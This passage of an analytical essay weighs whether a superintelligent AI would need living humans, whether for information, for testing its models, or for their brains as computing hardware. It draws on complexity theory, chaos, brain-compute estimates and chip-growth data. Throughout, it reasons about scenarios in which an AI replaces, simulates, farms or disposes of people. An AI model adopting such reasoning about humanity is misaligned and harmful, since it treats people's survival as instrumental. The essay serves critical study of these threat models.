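Steps 3 to 5 each draw on a real result in mathematics or physics. Applying those results to people is conjecture, and the post mostly presents it that way.

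### How long is the description of a life?

Step 3 is about the *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data x, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The first million digits of pi have low complexity because a few lines of code will print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list of tosses will print them.

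The "almost certainly" is a theorem, and the proof only involves counting. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings have no short program. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), if X is a random string of n bits, then

P(K(X) ≤ n − c) < 2^−c.

With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

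A record of a human life would probably compress a great deal, because people sleep most nights, take the same route to work and speak languages in which the next word is often easy to guess. No one could prove that it wouldn't. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system has a limit L, and that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand, which is far smaller than the record of even one day.

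Step 3 would not help people much even if it were true. If a record can't be compressed, the AI has to store it at full length, which takes a bigger disk but doesn't require living people. The record also covers only what has already happened, so the argument depends more on the next two steps, which concern the future.

### Processes with no shortcut

A process is *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all million. The standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*,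 describe it as the only one of the 256 that anyone has proved irreducible. Nobody has proved that a brain or a society is irreducible, though it seems plausible that both are irreducible in their details.

Irreducibility means that something, though not necessarily the original, has to run every step. A laptop, for example, can run rule 110 exactly. So if people are irreducible, an AI can't replace them with a formula, but it could replace them with a detailed simulation if it had enough computing power.

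It might not need the details either. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to *coarse-grain* each automaton, which means grouping its cells into blocks and predicting only some feature of each block. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They divided its cells into threes and recorded only whether all three were 1. That feature follows the very simple rule 128, so they could predict it without tracking the individual cells. They found at least one way to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules.

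This doesn't settle what an AI could predict about people. Many of the coarse-grained versions were no simpler than the originals. For rule 110, the simple version amounted to predicting that the pattern 01010 would never appear after the start, which is correct but not very interesting. Physics has better examples. *Prediction* (2010) points out that the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office each become unpredictable after a few collisions, yet physics works because physicists need only approximate answers, such as the temperature of the room. Human behaviour seems to lie somewhere between these cases. Forecasters can predict the number of births next year quite well, but they can't predict which song will be a hit.

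### Snooker balls and brains

A *chaotic* system follows fixed rules, but small differences at the start become large ones later. *Predicting the Future Using Physics* (Harrison, 2017) illustrates this with a simulation of four planets moving around two fixed suns. The planets start in the same place at slightly different speeds, travel close together for a while and then suddenly separate.

*AI Needs Us?* quotes a superintelligence in an Iain M. Banks story that can't predict where a snooker ball will go after more than six collisions. The University of Liverpool's *Newton's Snooker Challenge* explains why. The gravity of a 100 kg referee standing a metre from the cue ball pulls the ball about a hundred-millionth of a metre off course before it hits the first red. If the balls have a radius of 1 cm and are 1 m apart, each collision multiplies the error by about 50. The error is about a millimetre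 at the fourth collision. At the fifth it would be about 6 cm, three times the width of a ball, so the ball would miss its target completely.

A superintelligence could allow for the referee, but it could not measure its way around quantum mechanics. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how quickly quantum uncertainty grows in a game of billiards. If Δb is the uncertainty in where two balls first meet, l is the distance between collisions and r is a ball's radius, then after n collisions the uncertainty is

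Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ.

For real billiard balls, Δb is at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, which is smaller than a proton. But each collision multiplies it by about 70. After eight collisions it is as large as a ball, so nobody could know, even in principle, which ball would be hit next.

The post makes a more dramatic claim, that predicting the 56th collision would require accounting for every particle in the universe. It cites the physicist Michael Berry but seems to have mixed up two of his calculations. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* reports that Berry found a single electron matters after about 60 collisions between molecules, while the gravity of people around a billiard table matters after six or seven collisions between balls. The mistake makes little difference, since eight collisions are already too many to predict.

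Whether people are like billiard balls is less clear. Albrecht and Phillips trace the randomness of a coin toss to the thrower's nerves, whose signals vary in timing by about a millisecond. In their simple model, that is enough to change the coin's flight by half a turn, and they argue that the variation is quantum in origin. The brain could therefore amplify quantum noise into visible events, but it also seems to suppress noise. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a piece of rat cortex in which the random release of neurotransmitters made the activity diverge rapidly. When weak signals arrived from the thalamus, which relays input from the senses, the neurons could briefly fire at reliable times despite this chaos. People similarly give the same answer every time someone asks their name, even though their neurons never fire in quite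 the same way twice.

Step 5 is probably right about exact prediction. No AI could work out what a particular person will be saying at noon on a given day ten years from now. But a simulation that diverges from the original can still be a good guide to how things of that kind behave. Two games of snooker become completely different after a few shots, but you can learn how snooker is played from either one. Similarly, an AI that wanted to know how people react to famine or fame could use a simulated town that had diverged from the real one, as long as it was still realistic.

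Only real people could show the AI which possible future actually happens. *AI Needs Us?* suggests this might matter because a model of the world economy could work well until some small innovation or cultural shift made its forecasts wrong. That would be a problem for an AI that lived among people and depended on them. But an AI that got rid of people would no longer need to forecast their economy, so that need can't be its reason for keeping them.

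A defender could also argue that a simulation would get even the odds of human choices wrong. That would take more than ordinary quantum randomness, because quantum theory gives the probabilities and a simulation can draw random numbers to match. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explores a stronger possibility, Knightian freedom, in which some events are unpredictable in a way that probabilities can't describe. Aaronson considers, among other things, the no-cloning theorem, under which nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If human choices depended on such states, an AI could not copy a person exactly or calculate the odds of what they would do. This would be the best support for step 5, but there is no direct evidence for it, and Aaronson says he is sceptical of it.

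### Unpredictable is not the same as useful

*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* suggests that people may be valuable *because* they are unpredictable. But even very surprising information is worth nothing to an AI if it doesn't change any decision. For example, the engineer's report on a factory is worth nothing if the AI would have built the factory anyway.

Suppose an AI is about to launch a probe worth 1,000 units. There is a 1% chance that a valve has stuck, which would destroy the probe, and replacing the valve costs 50 units. With no more information, the AI launches without replacing the valve and accepts an expected loss of 10 units. If it can read a gauge that shows whether the valve has stuck, it replaces only a stuck valve, at an expected cost of 0.5 units. The reading is therefore worth 9.5 units. Now suppose the AI could also learn whether each of a thousand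 people will choose tea or coffee tomorrow, where each choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the drink choices supply 1,000 bits of information and the gauge supplies 0.08. But knowing the choices wouldn't change what the AI does with the probe, so those 1,000 bits are worth nothing for this decision.

An unpredictable process may not even have anything to teach. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata 48 steps ahead. With rule 15, whose patterns repeat, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, whose patterns look random, they made no progress. With rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving as they got more computing. To measure the difference, Finzi and colleagues look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X,

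|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

among programs that run within a time limit. The first term, the length of the program, is the structure that an observer with that much computing can learn. They call it *epiplexity*. The second term is the randomness that remains. Rule 30 has a great deal of randomness and almost no epiplexity.

This helps with the objection that the argument in *AI Needs Us?* also implies an AI should compute digits of pi for ever. The post's author replied that a superintelligence must value learning about increasingly complex things, and would therefore prefer people to pi. People are certainly more complex than pi by Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can print any number of its digits, but by that measure the AI should prefer the static on an old television to people. Epiplexity gives the author a better reply, because people are presumably more like rule 54 than rule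 30. They are hard to predict, but someone who studies them keeps finding patterns. This reply still only addresses where an AI could learn most. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, which would matter to an AI that wanted paperclips.

Another commenter made a more damaging objection, that people are relics. Nobody designed them to be informative, so an AI could create something better to study for almost any purpose. The commenter made an exception for purposes that refer to humanity or the past, which matters because nothing an AI builds from scratch will be as good a source of information about people as people themselves. But for an AI that only wants complexity, it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible source were a species that happened to evolve nearby.

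A defender can answer that evolution and history amount to billions of years of trial and error, which would be very hard to repeat. That is a good reason to preserve the results, but many of them are in genomes, libraries and the bodies of other species. The AI would have to keep people alive only for the information that nobody has recorded.

### Surprises as a check on the AI's models

*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* suggests that an AI might use human unpredictability to detect its own failures. If an AI optimised too hard for some internal measure, the measure might stop tracking what it was supposed to, a danger usually called Goodhart's law. People pursuing their own aims would keep producing results that didn't fit the measure. They would also create situations unlike anything in the AI's training, and its failures there would show the limits of its competence.

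But a surprise isn't always a sign of error. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain should expect three dry days in ten. An AI would learn that its model was wrong only if surprises came more often than the model predicted, or followed some pattern the model had missed.

Observing people also mainly tests the AI's model of people. If its forecasts of fashion kept failing, it would have little reason to doubt its theory of superconductors, which it could test much better in a laboratory. A thermometer reading can show that a model is wrong too, and it is just as independent of the AI's wishes. The same limit applies to using people as a check on Goodhart's law, because an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people needs an independent measurement of whatever it does care about.

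People would be a better test of the AI's predictions than a thermometer if it expected to deal with other minds it hadn't designed. If its methods for predicting minds repeatedly failed on humans, it should be less confident about using them on those other minds.

### People as evidence about aliens

When Sotala asked LessWrong in 2012 for examples of "They Will Need Us", one reader offered a version of this argument about aliens. The reader argued that a wide range of superintelligences, including one that only wanted gold atoms, would study their own origins closely to understand the aliens they might meet. Those aliens could be a mortal threat, and humanity is a large clue to what they might be like. The reader thought it could take billions of years to learn everything about aliens that studying humanity could reveal, but did not claim that as many as 99% of the superintelligences people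 were likely to build would reason this way.

A 2012 post about a paperclip maximiser that might meet a screwdriver maximiser has a similar but more specific idea. In it, the AI should study people, and not just anything complicated, because humans are the only known species to have built a technological civilisation, and an alien AI would presumably have come from one too.

Other readers in the thread doubted that this would save anyone. One thought that a single human generation, a very short time for an AI, would provide more than enough data. Another pointed out that studying an inexhaustible subject isn't necessarily the best use of additional resources. The AI could study other AIs, which might be more varied than people and would exist anyway. It could also create new forms of life to test particular hypotheses, or raise a few humans under controlled conditions and run many scenarios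 instead of observing the one that history produced. The original reader replied that history can't be replaced once it is lost, and that studying other species would leave out the most interesting part of the AI's origins.

The reply seems right about history, but the AI could keep the history without keeping the people. Humanity is only one example of a civilisation. Having one example is much better than having none, but watching it for another million years won't show how much civilisations differ. The most relevant period, when a species builds its first superintelligence, would also be over by the time the AI was deciding what to do with people. Watching them afterwards could show how a species lives alongside its AI, but that is a narrower question, and much of the answer would depend on what this particular AI did to them.

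### Can copies replace the originals?

*AI Needs Us?* accepts that a rough model of people would do for routine purposes, but argues that complex systems often turn on rare events, which a statistical model can miss. This is one of the few points in the debate that favour keeping a large population. Suppose one person in a hundred million does a certain kind of thing each year. The AI would see about 80 cases a year among eight billion people, but would wait about 10,000 years for the first case among 10,000 people. However, the rare events would still have to matter to a decision. Those most likely to matter to an AI without people are discoveries and inventions, and it would then be using people as thinkers again.

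The post about paperclips and screwdrivers makes a stronger claim, that simulation produces nothing new. On this view, a program that learns chess by playing itself only works out the implications of rules it already has. Finzi and colleagues reject this for any mind with limited computing power. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess and a simple learning procedure and ended with superhuman skill stored in megabytes of learned numbers. A mind with unlimited computing power might have gained nothing from this, but no such mind exists. The post is right in a narrower sense, because a simulation can't reveal whether its own assumptions are true. For example, an AI with a false theory of human grief could simulate many funerals without discovering the mistake.

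A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argued that an AI would therefore need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but that once the simulations were accurate, it would need neither the people nor, eventually, the simulations. The author doubted that calibration could ever succeed. Another commenter thought that an AI would need the original to verify even a successful simulation.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and had a language model simulate each of them. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This suggests that an AI could make useful predictions about people without copying every neuron. It doesn't show that a model could simulate someone going through a divorce or a war, which is much harder than predicting survey answers.

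The AI could check its simulation with fewer people than the argument implies. It could build the simulation from records up to a certain year and test it on the years that followed. It would need real people to try situations that have never come up, such as growing old on Mars, but not billions of them. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate how common a reaction is, give or take about three percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 reduces that margin to about one. Old records could also become more useful as the AI improved, because it might find patterns that earlier systems had missed. Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one giving the moves before the final position and the other giving the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from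 it once they had enough computing power.

Step 6 raises a different problem for simulation, which Banks called the Simming Problem in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. To get useful answers about a society, the simulator may have to model individuals in such detail that they think and suffer, and then ending the run amounts to genocide. Bostrom calls a similar worry "mind crime". An AI that didn't already care about such beings could switch them off once it had its answer, so step 6 assumes the concern for minds that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. *AI Needs Us?* adds that destroying a simulation could erase valuable data, but the AI could save the data first.

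If detailed simulations contain people, an AI that replaced humanity with them would still be keeping people of a sort, perhaps a great many. It would also be keeping people if it ran what one commenter called physical simulations, thousands of real planets where real people live under an artificial sky. In either case, the AI would have no reason to make their lives good, since it would choose their conditions for what it could learn from them. A reader in the 2012 thread pointed out that an accurate re-creation of human history would consist largely of short and miserable lives.

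## The human brain as a computing resource

An AI that learned nothing from people might still want their brains as hardware. Premise 1 is stronger for computing power than for ideas. Turchin thought that a young AI might use humanity's brains as a supercomputer. According to a popular but disputed story, the machines in an early script of *The Matrix* (1999) farmed people as processors, but the studio changed the processors to batteries because it feared confusing the audience.

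Eight billion human brains may well do more computing than all the AI chips in the world, at least for the next few years, but it is much less clear that anyone other than the people themselves can use that computing power.

### How much computing would match a brain?

The usual unit of computing power is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and tried four methods to estimate the answer.

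The *mechanistic* method, which Carlsmith trusts most, adds up the work of imitating the signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On average a neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. If it takes 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each arrival, the total is

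(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The model must also compute whether each neuron fires. Simplified models of firing use 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The upper end assumes a more detailed model of the neuron's electrical currents than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, but it plausibly falls in the same range, partly because some learning happens slowly. The brain's other signals, including various chemical ones, may be important to thought without adding much to the total.

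The *functional* method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion, and neural networks that predict its output need something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as big as the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by that range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain from Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the neural networks.

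Another estimate is based on vision. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories uses about 10⁹ operations per photograph, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so a computer would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match them. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, which would put the whole brain at only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. Allowing for the visual cortex's other functions, and for the mistakes these networks make and people don't, would raise the estimate. Carlsmith gives this functional method less weight because it involves so much guesswork.

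The *limit* method uses physics. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to match it, about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. That assumption is uncertain, but Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher. The *communication* method uses the amount of traffic between parts of the brain as evidence of its capacity, but the report discusses this method only briefly.

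Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are rough estimates, and the choice of experts consulted may have favoured lower figures.

Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), explains what such a number means by comparing the brain to a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do what the steel bridge does. That wouldn't tell you the smallest number of bricks you need, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

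An AI that kept a human brain would not gain 10¹⁵ operations a second to use as it liked, because that figure estimates the computing needed to match what a brain does. The estimate does put a rough ceiling on the brain's value. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the right software can do anything a brain can do, the brain's thinking is worth no more to the AI than that much computing. The economist Pascual Restrepo's model of wages rests on this kind of reasoning. Emulating a particular person might take far more computing, but an AI that only wants the work done doesn't need an emulation.

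### Eight billion brains and the world's chips

Suppose, generously, that the AI could use all of it. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each make 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which around 16 million were probably running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their theoretical peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, because AI companies now widely use such low-precision arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, twice the central estimate for a brain, so 20 million can do about 4 × 10²². On these figures, the world's brains did 200 times as much computing as its AI chips, or 400 times as much if the chips used 16-bit arithmetic, which halves an H100's speed.

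The lead is shrinking quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a newer figure of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which leaves out a surge of roughly six-fold in 2023. If the total stock grows at the same rate as sales, the time the chips need to catch up is

t = ln(the brains' lead) / ln(growth per year).

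| Computing per brain | Brains' lead at the end of 2025 | Years to catch up at 3.3-fold growth | Years to catch up at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2 times | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 200 times | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 20,000 times | 8.3 | 10.8 |

If the lowest estimate is right, the chips have probably overtaken the brains already. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, the chips would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and on the central estimate the brains would then have a little under 80 times as much computing power as the chips. Li also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, so counting operations understates how quickly the chips are improving at useful work.

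Extending these trends far into the future would be rash. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. To keep capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year, reaching $26 trillion after five years, around a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI argues that such growth would be possible only if AI itself began to speed up the economy dramatically.

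Even without that, the chips would probably catch up. This would take about 13 years from now if spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, computing power per dollar kept improving at the same rate, and no chips wore out. A wait of that length might matter a lot to an AI making its first plans, but hardly at all to one that expected to exist for thousands of years.

Comparing chips with brains in FLOP/s favors chips in one respect, because it leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs, but acknowledges that memory is often the tighter limit in practice. Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network the size of a human brain, reported that storing its connection strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it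 would take 125,000 of them to hold one brain in this form, and 20 million could hold only 160 brains. With a more compact format that uses one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, 20 million could hold 16,000.

By this measure, humanity was ahead of the chips by a factor of at least half a million. But the synapses already hold people's memories, languages and skills, and an AI that wanted to store something else in them would have to teach it to the person.

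### What a joule buys

An AI with a limited supply of electricity might care more about computing per joule than total computing. Whether brains or chips are more efficient depends on how much of a person's energy use you count. The table uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and an H100 with a rated power of 700 watts. The last column doubles the H100's power to 1,400 watts, because Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it.

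| Power counted per person | Operations per joule | Relative to the H100 alone | Relative to the H100 in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 watts | 5 × 10¹³ | 18 times | 35 times |
| Whole body, 100 watts | 1 × 10¹³ | 3.5 times | 7 times |
| Average energy use per person worldwide, 2,300 watts | 4 × 10¹¹ | 0.15 times | 0.3 times |

The world's brains together run on about 160 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that more than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. The brains therefore use around 16 times as much power as the chips and, on the central estimate, do about 270 times as much computing.

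The first row of the table covers only neurons, but a brain also needs a heart, lungs and a stomach. The third row is a little unfair to people because it counts the energy used by their homes, cars and factories, but not the energy used by the factory that made the H100. An AI that wanted only the brains could use much less than 2,300 watts on each of them, but it would have to keep people in something like a battery farm. Under premise 5, the AI would leave people free, so they would still use energy for things like heating their homes and visiting relatives.

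All of these ratios depend on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If a brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, it performs fewer operations per joule than an H100, even at 20 watts. If it does 10¹⁷, a person using 2,300 watts is still about 15 times as efficient as the chip alone. Whether the brain is vastly more efficient than a computer therefore depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred either way.

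Chips are also getting more efficient, but more slowly than their numbers are growing. Based on the speeds and power ratings that Epoch AI lists, an H100 does about 1.8 times as many operations per joule as its predecessor, the A100, and Google's TPU v7 does about 1.7 times as many as the H100. The brain's efficiency lead falls from 18 times over the H100 to about 10 times over the TPU v7, and the body's lead falls from 3.5 times to about 2. Chips would match the body's efficiency after a few more generations of similar gains, since human metabolism won't improve in that time.

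### Could energy rule out a superintelligence?

A much stronger claim for the brain's efficiency comes from two neuroscientists. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Their equation is

E = B × f × G × s,

where B is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts instead of the usual 20. The factor f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Their best guess is

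12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts,

about 2% of the power of the Sun. If the AI had to surpass only one person, it would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, around 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They compare that with 12 watts, and multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. (Their value for f is about four times what these inputs give, which makes no difference to a conclusion this extreme.)

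The calculation estimates the energy needed to simulate a brain, which may be very different from the energy needed to do what a brain does. The same method would estimate a pocket calculator's power consumption from the power needed to simulate every electron in its circuits. Stiefel and Coggan expect this objection and agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure. But they insist that it has to carry out the same amount of computation, and they say that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". They allow for a thousandfold reduction at most.

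This is the real disagreement with Carlsmith, who counts only the processes that affect the signals a cell sends. One way to test which view is closer to the truth is to compare the Blue Brain simulation with the limit that Landauer's principle suggests for a 20-watt brain. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would do about 4 × 10²³ operations for each second of thought, some 60 times that limit. Unless the limit is badly wrong, most of those operations represent biological detail that a machine could leave out and still do the same thinking.

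The AI systems of 2026 are a second reason for doubt. If all the world's AI chips and their data centres drew 20 gigawatts, that would be about a fifty-thousandth of the power needed, according to the equation, for a mind three times as capable as one person. Systems using only part of those chips did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts. Stiefel and Coggan say that success in limited domains is no proof of human-level intelligence, and they may be right that today's systems lack some human abilities. But an AI deciding whether it needed human brains would want to know whether it could do a task without them, and would have no reason to insist on doing as much computation as they do.

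If Stiefel and Coggan were right about energy after all, there would be no superintelligence on ordinary chips to need human brains. One might still be possible on other hardware. They suggest that large organic molecules, arranged on the same principles as living cells, could compute as efficiently as a brain. An AI that followed this suggestion would build artificial brain tissue and wouldn't need people for it.

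### Ten bits per second

So far this section has counted everything that goes on inside the brain, but an AI could use only the brain's output, which is surprisingly small. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. Meister was one of the neuroscientists that Carlsmith consulted.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character could in principle carry almost five bits, but English is so predictable that each carries only about one, as Claude Shannon found by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people playing video games, memorising packs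 of cards and studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. The senses take in something like a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of what they take in.

If everyone on Earth worked at this rate without sleeping, humanity's output would be

8 × 10⁹ people × 10 bits per second = 80 gigabits per second.

In a typical server for training AI, each H100 GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. One connection could carry everything that eight billion people had to say using a fifth of its capacity.

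Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works much faster than this when it controls the body. A person walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it, and a count of deliberate choices leaves out all of these adjustments. They seem to be right, but the extra processing is of little use to an AI because it serves to keep the person upright.

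A better objection is that a short answer can take a lot of thought. A referee who spends a month on a paper and then writes "reject" has sent the editor about one bit. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations and puts out 10 bits each second, it does 10¹⁴ operations for every bit, which is well suited to some problems. The slow output rules out jobs with large results, such as rendering a film or predicting the weather, but not asking people hard questions that have short answers.

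The questions also have to be short, because people take in words slowly. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20 characters a second, so an AI could not have a person read a terabyte of measurements. People could therefore help only with problems that are quick to state, hard to solve and quick to answer. But people who solve those problems for an AI are giving it advice, so their value depends on what they add to its own answer. The experiments on human–AI teams suggest that they add less as the AI improves.

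### Why a brain can't run someone else's program

An AI looking for hardware wants to run its own programs. People can do this in principle, but slowly. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he had in mind a clerk with pencil and paper, and anyone patient enough can follow any program by hand. If a person takes 100 seconds to multiply two seven-digit numbers, all eight billion people together could do 80 million multiplications a second, half the top speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. Seven-digit numbers need 32-bit arithmetic, and a single H100 GPU peaks at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, more than 800,000 times the human total.

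A computer may need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match a brain, yet the brain may perform only one hundredth of an operation per second on request. This is because a brain's wiring is its program. A computer keeps its program in memory, where it can be replaced in seconds, so the same chip can model protein folding and then generate pictures. A brain's abilities lie in the strengths of at least 10¹⁴ synapses, which also do much of the computing. Nobody can measure all these strengths in a living person, let alone set new ones. The only practical way to change them is to teach the person, which takes years for anything difficult.

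The brain also has little spare capacity for an AI to use. It is already busy with seeing, balancing, remembering and avoiding danger, and it has to sleep. If an AI found a way to rewrite the synapses, it would erase the person in the process, and it would still have to feed the body to keep the blank neural computer running.

People can do computing work using abilities their brains already have. In 2008 Luis von Ahn and colleagues described reCAPTCHA, which required website visitors to type two distorted words to prove they were human. The system had the correct answer for only one of them. The other was a word that software had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper. In the first year visitors deciphered more than 440 million such words, mostly without knowing they were doing a job.

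This was a real use of human brains as a computing resource, and the task suited them well because every visitor could already read and each question and answer was very short. But within about six years, Google had software that could read the hardest of these puzzles with more than 99% accuracy, so it no longer needed people for that. An AI might find other human skills like this, but they would be useful to it only until it learned them, and people's answers would be good data for training it.

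### Implants and neurons in a dish

Electrodes can pick up signals directly from neurons, without the person typing or talking, so a defender could hope that they would remove the limit of 10 bits per second.

Brain implants have so far brought people back towards the ordinary human rate of communication, but not past it. In 2024 the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, which has 1,024 electrodes, moved a cursor by thought at about 8 bits per second, according to the company. In the same year a team at the University of California, Davis, fitted 256 electrodes in a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. The system turned his attempts at speech into text at around 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. At one bit per character, that is less than 3 bits per second. These devices have transformed what their users can do, but they work by reading what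 someone is trying to do, so their speed is limited by how much a person can try to do at once.

An implant can extract information faster if it reads something other than intentions. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second in sheep, using their brain activity to identify the sounds they were hearing. An AI would gain nothing from this, because it could record the sounds directly.

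Putting information into the brain is harder still. In 2021 a team in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could make out simple shapes and some letters. In an experiment called BrainNet, published in 2019, researchers at the University of Washington linked the brains of three people without surgery so that they could play a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether a falling block should turn. A cap of electrodes read each decision, and a magnetic pulse to the third person's head passed it on as a flash of light. The groups got about 81% of the blocks right. Each message was a single bit and took many seconds to send, which is much slower than speech.

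An implant with a thousand electrodes records from at most a few thousand of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. To make general use of a brain, an implant would have to read from and write to a large share of the rest. Better implants will surely come, and an AI could design them faster than people can. But an AI that could build an implant that capable would understand neurons very well, and would probably have easier ways to use them than operating on eight billion people.

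The easiest way for a sentient AI to compute with human neurons might be to grow its own. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical signals indicated the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed. Within five minutes the cultures were keeping the ball in play for longer, though they never became good at the game. In 2025 the company began selling a self-contained version of the system for about $35,000, with human neurons that it said could live for up to six months.

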